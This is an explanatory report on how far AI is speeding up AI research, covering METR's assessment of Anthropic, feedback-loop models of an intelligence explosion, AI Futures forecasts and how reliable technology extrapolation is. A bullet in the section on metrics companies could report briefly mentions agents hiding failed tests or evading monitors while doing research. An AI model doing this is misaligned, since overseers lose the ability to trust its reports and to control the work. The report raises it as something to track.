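Figures from inside AI companies have been higher. Anthropic reported in the spring, citing a survey, that its Mythos model made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted this and asked the company to either define its claim precisely or leave the survey out. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, a forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from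 1.4 times at the start of the year.

By October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from the best internal model at about 12 times, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure comes from informal emoji polls, and METR gave it very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised one of the company's staff surveys for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

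### Eight times as much code

Records of finished work don't rely on people's impressions, which can be wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers added eight times as much finished code per day to its shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Output per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting lines for an engineer to copy, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

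Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried.

Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If every experiment needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because even instant coding would only double the time left for everything else. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers can replace some other work with extra code, for instance by running a quick test instead of thinking a question through.

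A common model, called Cobb-Douglas, raises the amount of code and the amount of other work each to a power equal to its share of the job, then multiplies the results. With equal shares, eight times as much code and the same amount of other work produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If coding was only a third of the job, research increases by the cube root of 8, so it doubles.

The argument's weak point is the quality of the code. If half of it is padding or serves experiments that hardly matter, useful code has increased only fourfold, and the gain with equal shares falls from 2.8 to 2. If three-quarters is, the gain falls to 1.4. One reader of Kwa's post objected that easier coding lets people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Still, the argument makes it hard to believe both that the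 code is nearly as useful as before and that researchers have gained very little.

### What AI does and what people still do

Coding was the first part of AI research to speed up. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

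AI has also had early success at making programs more efficient. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But a program that can run 52 times faster was very inefficient at first. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste, the best model METR tested found a further 1.5% improvement.

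AI has also taken on routine work around experiments, such as monitoring training runs for faults. People still choose which questions to pursue, interpret ambiguous results and decide what goes into a large training run. This division of work fits the idea that AI first masters tasks whose results are easy to check.

People's lead in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, may already be shrinking. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so better programming could not explain a better score. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, needing about 43 hours on a chip where that expert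 needed 100.

This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best model matched the best experts around the middle of 2026. In March, Redwood Research had found that taste was still improving substantially more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks.

Eight tasks are a small sample, and tasks chosen by someone else leave out a large part of research taste, since a laboratory's research leaders have to decide which problems deserve a year of work and thousands of chips. METR found models weak at a task closer to that. Its staff judged that none of the AI evaluations the models designed were useful. But if TasteVal's result holds for ordinary experiments, AI can ease the shortage of computing power as well as of programmers, because researchers who choose experiments better can learn more with the same chips.

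### METR inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's research with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, mostly for analysing the data.

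METR's central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, affected this result. Without them, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI.) Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model, before the newest data were available.

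The uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only errors in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, Anthropic would have made about 13 months of progress in a year, a change too small for most people to notice.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Public data suggest a similar figure for the industry. The best public score on Epoch AI's own index has risen roughly 1.4 times as fast since August 2025 as over the longer run, though the two periods overlap.

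Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far the improvement extends to open-ended work.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

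METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The remaining explanation was better research, which could come from AI, more or better staff, or luck. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

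The 80% refers only to the extra progress. If Anthropic used to gain 100 units of capability a year and now gains 200, AI supplies 80 of the additional 100. Without AI the company would gain 120, so AI multiplies its progress by about 1.7. That is far below the 12-fold gain staff reported in their own work, as we would expect if computing power and judgement limit what faster work can achieve.

AI had this effect mainly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this view, because its assessment of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

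METR gives reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The index mainly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make its present pace look more impressive. In the other direction, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

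### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions. He promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its own pace.

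McCandlish's reasoning is plausible for a recipe that competitors could copy, but weaker for a bare growth rate, which would be little help to a competitor trying to match it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the findings looked, since it was about to sell shares to the public. METR has interests too, because it depends on companies for access. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

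In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which an outsider reading "not yet" would have had no reason to suspect.

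### What companies could report

Regular measurements would be more useful than an occasional investigation. Chan and colleagues, in their 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose several that companies could track:

- **How researchers spend their time.** If coding falls from half of the working week to a tenth while output rises, AI has probably taken over much of the coding. The hours that remain show where people are still needed.
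- **The share of research spending that goes on computing and other capital instead of staff.** A company that spends $60 million on computing for research and $40 million on researchers has a capital share of 60%. If AI does more of the work, this share should rise, though it would also rise if the company simply ran larger experiments.
- **Incidents in which AI systems subvert the research they are helping with.** An agent might hide a failed test or evade a monitor. More incidents would suggest that people were losing control of the work they had handed over.
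- **Whether safety research speeds up as much as work on capabilities.** A doubling of both would have very different consequences from a doubling of capabilities alone.

None of these measures the speed-up directly, but each is harder to distort than a poll of how productive people feel. They would also show effects that a benchmark index misses. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

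## What happens to the path as AI takes over AI research?

If better AI speeds up AI research enough, forecasts that extend past trends will give dates that are too late, and capabilities that would have arrived years apart could arrive within months of each other. This depends on whether the research AI adds outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Published estimates put the two effects close to equal, so forecasts differ widely. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to take over AI research during 2027. The same month, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

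### The feedback loop

AI does part of the research that finds better AI algorithms. Those algorithms make AI more capable or let the same chips run more copies of it, which adds research labour for the next round. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether better software alone could keep this loop accelerating.

Most models of the loop use an equation that economists developed for technological progress in general:

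Growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of software. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work.
- R is the amount of research, and c is a constant.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as much research to double its pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of research produces.

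While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Once AI does all of it, R can grow in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β exceeds 1.

The table shows what this means if λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months.

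| β | λ/β | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 12 months | 44 months |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so fast that the equation reaches infinity after about 20 months. Real software would hit some limit before then, but the equation doesn't show where. In the last row, progress continues but slows, even though AI does all the research.

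### Estimates of the ratio

When research effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually improves λ/β times as fast, so researchers can estimate the ratio by comparing how often each has doubled. Algorithms have recently been improving about threefold a year, which is 1.6 doublings. If the research effort behind them doubled once a year, the ratio would be 1.6. If it grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's computing power did, the ratio would be 0.8. The estimate therefore depends on whether one counts researchers, chips or a mixture, and no company publishes good figures for all of them.

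In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, the loop would fade quickly, and at the high end, progress would accelerate very sharply.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI progress into capability, which lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and efficiency, which gets more output from each chip on the tasks AI already does. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires fast progress in both. If AI remains able to do only 90 of 100 necessary tasks, the ten left to people will eventually limit the pace of research, however efficiently AI does the rest. If AI learns all 100 without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more tasks, with less computing power for each.

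Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli found that capability was probably improving fast enough and that efficiency was borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) measures the feedback loop between AI and AI research by multiplying the strengths of its links. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, and each 1% of extra research output improves AI by 0.8%. The strengths are then 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The first 10% gain leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of roughly 17%. The loop can sustain itself only if the product reaches 1. Wu's rough calculation put the actual product below 1 in September 2026, but rising.

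In the same month, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale like Wu's, its present strength would be a product of 0.1 to 0.2, so the loop would add only 11% to 25% to any initial gain. One of his arguments was that AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating, which is hard to maintain after METR's assessment of Anthropic, published two months later.

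His argument about diminishing returns has more support. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found AI progress had accelerated, but each unit of progress required more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because λ/β can still be above 1 when ideas are getting harder to find (β above zero).

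### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, but the simplest version of the equation treats it as a single input. AI can multiply the labour far faster than factories can make chips. If the number of chips is fixed, research that depends equally on both inputs grows only with the square root of labour. A ratio of 1.2 would then fall to 0.6, and the feedback loop would weaken over time. For the ratio to stay above 1, labour would have to account for more than 83% of research.

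This calculation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing chips. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, extra AI researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use. A chip shortage matters much less if labour is a good substitute for chips.

The evidence is split on whether a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute labour and computing power for each other. In their first analysis, the two were good substitutes. In their second, which allowed for experiments having to grow as the leading models do, they were complements, so scarce chips would hold research back.

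The difference depends on how well results from small experiments carry over to large models. A company with enough chips for ten full-size experiments a year can still run only ten after it gains a million AI researchers, but it could instead run 10,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. If the results carry over, the small experiments ease the chip shortage, and better algorithms ease it further by reducing the compute each one needs. If they don't, the company has to wait for the results of its ten full-size experiments.

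Better research taste is another way to work around the shortage. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best recruited experts at choosing experiments. This result therefore matters more for the loop than another gain in coding speed would.

In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went quickly from useless to superhuman by persistently trying easy ideas that people had missed. The comparison fits generating ideas better than testing them. A program can check a proof with very little computation, while testing an idea about training a model may take thousands of chips for weeks.

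Training time sets another limit. A new algorithm improves the AI doing the research only after a company has trained a model with it. If each new model takes three months to train, an idea that researchers have in the first week can't improve that AI until the end of the third month. Better algorithms can shorten training, so this delay slows the loop rather than stopping it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added training runs to its forecasting model, which lowered the model's estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

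### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Tom Davidson built the first detailed forecast around this loop, the Full Takeoff Model. He took the estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI from Cotra's biological anchors and added the effect of AI on research. The model divides research on software and chips into many tasks, which AI takes over gradually as effective compute rises. The share of tasks that AI does and the computing power for running AI and for experiments determine how fast software improves. Better software multiplies effective compute, so AI can take over more tasks.

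The main unknown is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of the tasks than to do 20% of them. If it needs 10,000 times as much and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years. If automation raises growth to a hundredfold a year halfway through, it takes three.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the feedback loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts Davidson's forecast at 2040 and adds that recent data on chips and algorithms would bring it to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gave 2034. Apart from the decade due to the loop, most of the change came from faster growth in the inputs.

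### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model tracks four main milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
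| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | As far above the best people as twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first stage runs up to the Automated Coder. In the original version, the authors estimated the effective compute needed by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the length they thought an Automated Coder would need. They then allowed for three things that could change the trend: growth in chips and staff may slow, AI is speeding up research, and each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the one before. They favoured the third because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

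That choice has a large effect. With project lead Daniel Kokotajlo's other assumptions from December 2025, steady doubling would have delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Steady doubling at the recent rate of about once every four months would have given 2030. The required horizon was just as uncertain. Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80% reliability was enough or whether it had to be 100 years. At four months per doubling, going from a one-month horizon to a 100-year horizon would take almost three and a half years.

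The second stage runs from AC to SAR, and its length depends on research taste. Automated coding lets a company prepare experiments almost instantly, but it soon has more experiments than its chips can run. Further gains in coding then matter less and less, while better research taste still raises the value of every experiment the company runs. By August 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland both assumed that the best human researchers get about four times as much from each experiment as typical researchers do. The second stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly.

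In the third stage, AI does all the research. In the median case in December 2025, if only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before, but doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. The model also includes growth in chips, so progress can continue even where better taste alone would not sustain it. Outcomes ranged from superintelligence within months of SAR to a long wait for more computing power.

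The order of the milestones partly follows from their definitions. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) replaces an entire research team, so it must be able to write the team's code and can't come before AI masters coding. Putting TED-AI after SAR is more of an assumption. The authors expect AI to master the skills used in AI research before it matches experts in everything else, and they describe their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Coding and research taste could also arrive closer together than the stages suggest. If models already choose ordinary experiments better than experts do, as TasteVal found, an Automated Coder might soon become an SAR.

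### A forecast from three numbers

By August 2026 the authors preferred to forecast the Automated Coder from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, set out a version that needs only three numbers. These were Kokotajlo's estimates:

1. AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast.
2. Uplift minus one doubles every five months.
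3. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The calculation subtracts one from uplift because useless AI has an uplift of 1, so only the amount above 1 comes from AI. That amount was 1 in August 2026 and has to reach 19. This takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings, which is 21 months, so it would reach 19 in May 2028.

The first number is the least certain. METR's coding trial earlier in the year had measured 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while an Anthropic staff survey had given 4. An earlier survey had given 1.25 just seven months before, which implied much faster growth. Kokotajlo partly deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The table shows how many months after August 2026 the Automated Coder would arrive under different assumptions.

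| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 19 |

The target matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, would add less than four months. This is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where disagreement about the target alone could move the date by years. The method's weakness is that nobody measures uplift reliably, and programmers have misjudged their own.

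The full model also lets the doubling time shrink as AI nears full automation. This was one reason Kokotajlo's median, November 2027, was earlier than the date from the simple calculation. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. All three assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development.

The authors also extrapolated AI companies' revenue growth to estimate when revenue would reach the level they would expect an Automated Coder to earn. Uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which they found encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs to all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

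### From 2027 to 2032 and back

In April 2025 the project's first model forecast a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. With its median settings it gave January 2027. The December 2025 model gave December 2031 for the same milestone. According to AI Futures Project, the delay of about five years had four parts:

- About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation of coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and part of it contained a bug.
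- About one year came from updated estimates, mainly of how fast time horizons were growing.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in chips and staff.
- About one year came from counting computing power for experiments, which the old model had ignored.

Most of the change therefore came from fixing the model rather than from new evidence about AI. Lifland had already distrusted the first model and put his own median at 2030, later than the model's output.

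The forecasts then moved earlier again. These are the medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first shift to agentic coding, which had advanced faster than the authors expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. In December he had thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace, but the trends sped up.

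The largest revision came after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. He had also given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

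Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of progress comes from better algorithms and half from larger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up. Research on algorithms must then run 2.4 times as fast to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold. If that research depends equally on labour and chips, and the supply of chips is fixed, AI has to multiply research labour almost sixfold.

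The authors checked the new date with several methods:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the effect of each Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of AI's effect on their labour | Mid-2028 |
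| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The last method needs the most caution. Out of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have reached a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Those runs may have done so because their assumptions were right, but if the model itself is wrong, they may have reached the right number for the wrong reason and be a poor guide to what follows. The date also moves later if the simulations must match a smaller acceleration, 1.2-fold, in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

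The other methods are simpler, and some leave out further acceleration, which would make SAR arrive sooner. But several depend on Anthropic's data or on workers' impressions, so they could share an error. METR puts the total acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, its own effect could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.1-fold. An effect of 1.2-fold would leave little reason for such a large revision. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from narrowing that range. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said the assessment "is missing too much".

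The largest correction in December 2025 reduced the modeled effect of AI on research before full automation, and METR's estimate later contradicted that part of the model. The first model should have included diminishing returns, but its replacement seems to underestimate AI's effect.

### Erdil's opposing forecast

In a debate in late November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

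Erdil accepts that AI can speed up research, but doubts that a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data could sustain the loop long enough for an explosion, meaning perhaps ten years of progress in six months. That would require AI to make many tenfold gains in how efficiently it uses those resources. A twofold acceleration at one company is some evidence that this could happen, but it covers only the beginning of the process. The loop might make progress several times faster and then run short of useful experiments. Erdil called the explosion "10-20% likely" over the next three years.

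Kokotajlo replied that AI would more likely than not take over the whole research process in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. Current weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to learn something, would disappear along the way. The forecast therefore depends less on today's methods, but it assumes that automated researchers can find the missing breakthroughs with the chips they have.

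Erdil has moved towards Kokotajlo's position. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI no sooner than 2045 and considered an intelligence explosion implausible. Besiroglu compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines were only one part of a change that also needed new farming methods, transport, law, finance and cities. The comparison is still a good argument about the economy as a whole, but it is weaker against a feedback loop confined to AI research, which needs few changes outside the companies doing that research.

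The remaining gap between 20% and 50% is smaller than the two reputations suggest. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, so Erdil would move to 50% after seeing evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Better data on algorithmic efficiency, which Tadepalli found to be the largest source of uncertainty, could plausibly be that strong, either for or against an explosion.

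### Shorter gaps between milestones

The table shows how the loop could shorten the time between milestones without changing their order. The gaps between milestones are invented and total 12 years at the old pace.

| Gap | At the old pace | If the speed-up rises from 3 to 10 to 30 | If the speed-up stays at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC to SAR | 3 years | 12 months | 12 months |
| SAR to TED-AI | 3 years | 4 months | 12 months |
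| TED-AI to ASI | 6 years | 2 months | 24 months |
| **Total** | **12 years** | **18 months** | **4 years** |

If the speed-up keeps rising, the last gap between milestones is the largest but takes the least time to cross. A single training run could take longer than the time between two milestones, so a company might go from one model to the next without seeing the stage in between. If chips limit the speed-up to 3, the milestones still arrive early, but people have a year or more with each kind of AI before the next arrives.

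In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. His model's estimates were 26% and 43%. He raised the second figure mainly because the model doesn't account for AI speeding up chip design and production. That speedup takes longer to have an effect than better software, but it could matter within a year or so.

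### What could still lag

Using AI to do AI research speeds up work that AI can do on a computer. It has less effect on tasks that also need new machines, physical trials or slow feedback, and this difference can reverse the order in which capabilities arrive.

Suppose an AI that can plan legal strategy at an expert level needs six years of software progress at the old pace, while a robot that can wire a house needs only two, plus three years for engineers to build and test it. At the old pace, the robot arrives after five years and the legal AI after six. If software progress becomes ten times as fast, the legal AI arrives after about seven months, while the robot still takes more than three years, so both arrive sooner but in the opposite order.

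Medicine has a similar limit. If a new drug takes one year to design and six to test in patients, designing it instantly would only cut the total from seven years to six. TED-AI could therefore exist well before the treatments it designs reach hospitals. Its definition also requires no physical skills.

Some mental work could also lag. Wu distinguishes narrow ability at AI research from broad ability at economically valuable tasks, because AI might get much better at the first but not the second. AI companies have plenty of data on their own experiments and can score many of them automatically, but they have far less data on how to manage a hospital or settle a family dispute. If research ability did improve much faster, SAR might arrive on the AI Futures Project's schedule and TED-AI years later, unless the automated researchers also learned how to train AI on tasks with little data.

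However, physical skills may lag less than past experience suggests, because part of the problem in robotics is software. Even Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

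## How reliable are long-range projections of technology?

AI forecasters usually have only a few years of data, but other technologies have price records going back decades. Researchers have used those records to test how well simple extrapolation would have worked. It worked fairly well for technologies that improved steadily, and its errors grew predictably with the length of the forecast. AI lacks several of the conditions behind that success, including a fixed unit of measurement and a long record.

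### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. People now use "Moore's law" more broadly for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage each year. Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. As formulas:

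- Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−rt), where t is time in years.
- Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w), where x is cumulative production.

Under Moore's law, a technology improves as time passes, whatever anyone does, whereas under Wright's law it improves because people learn by making more of it.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before some past year and then forecasting the years that followed. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times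 as much between technologies as between formulas.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cumulative production grows 30% a year and cost falls 10% a year. Production then doubles every 2.6 years, and cost falls 24% with each doubling, so "10% a year" and "24% per doubling" describe the same history. The laws' predictions differ only when production growth changes. If it slowed to 5% a year, Moore's law would still predict a 10% annual fall in cost, while Wright's law would predict 2%. Nagy and colleagues had few technologies whose annual production had fallen much, so they could not properly test which law is right when growth stops.

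*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on Moore's law and Wright's law usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between the two adds little evidence that a forecast is right.

### How error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors in such forecasts should be. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks have lasting effects because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. If a shortage raises the cost this year, the cost has no tendency to return to its earlier trend.

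The forecaster estimates the drift as the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it τ years into the future. Two errors follow:

- New shocks accumulate. If the yearly shocks have standard deviation K, then τ of them have a combined variance of K²τ.
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong, because it includes past shocks. Its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m.

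Farmer and Lafond add the two and include a correction because K is itself an estimate:

Expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

For solar panels, cost fell about 10% a year, K was 0.15, and the data covered 33 yearly changes. For a forecast five years ahead, the squared error is 0.0225 × 32/30 × 5.76, or 0.138. Its square root is 0.37, and e^0.37 is about 1.45, so the actual price would typically differ from the forecast by a factor of 1.45 in either direction. The table gives the corresponding factor for 20 years, and for a forecaster with only five years of data.

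| Length of past record | Typical error 5 years ahead | Typical error 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 33 years | 1.45-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 5 years | 2.0-fold | 8.3-fold |

New shocks cause most of the error even in 20-year forecasts based on 33 years of data. With only five years of data, misjudging the drift, or average rate of change, causes 80% of the squared error at that horizon. Cotra's biological anchors forecast went wrong in a similar way, because its error about how fast algorithms improve compounded over decades.

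If a forecast gets the price of a technology wrong, it also gets wrong the date when the technology reaches a given price. If the logarithm of the price of solar panels falls by 0.10 a year, an error of 0.37 in that logarithm means that panels reach a given price about four years earlier or later than forecast. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the error is almost nine years.

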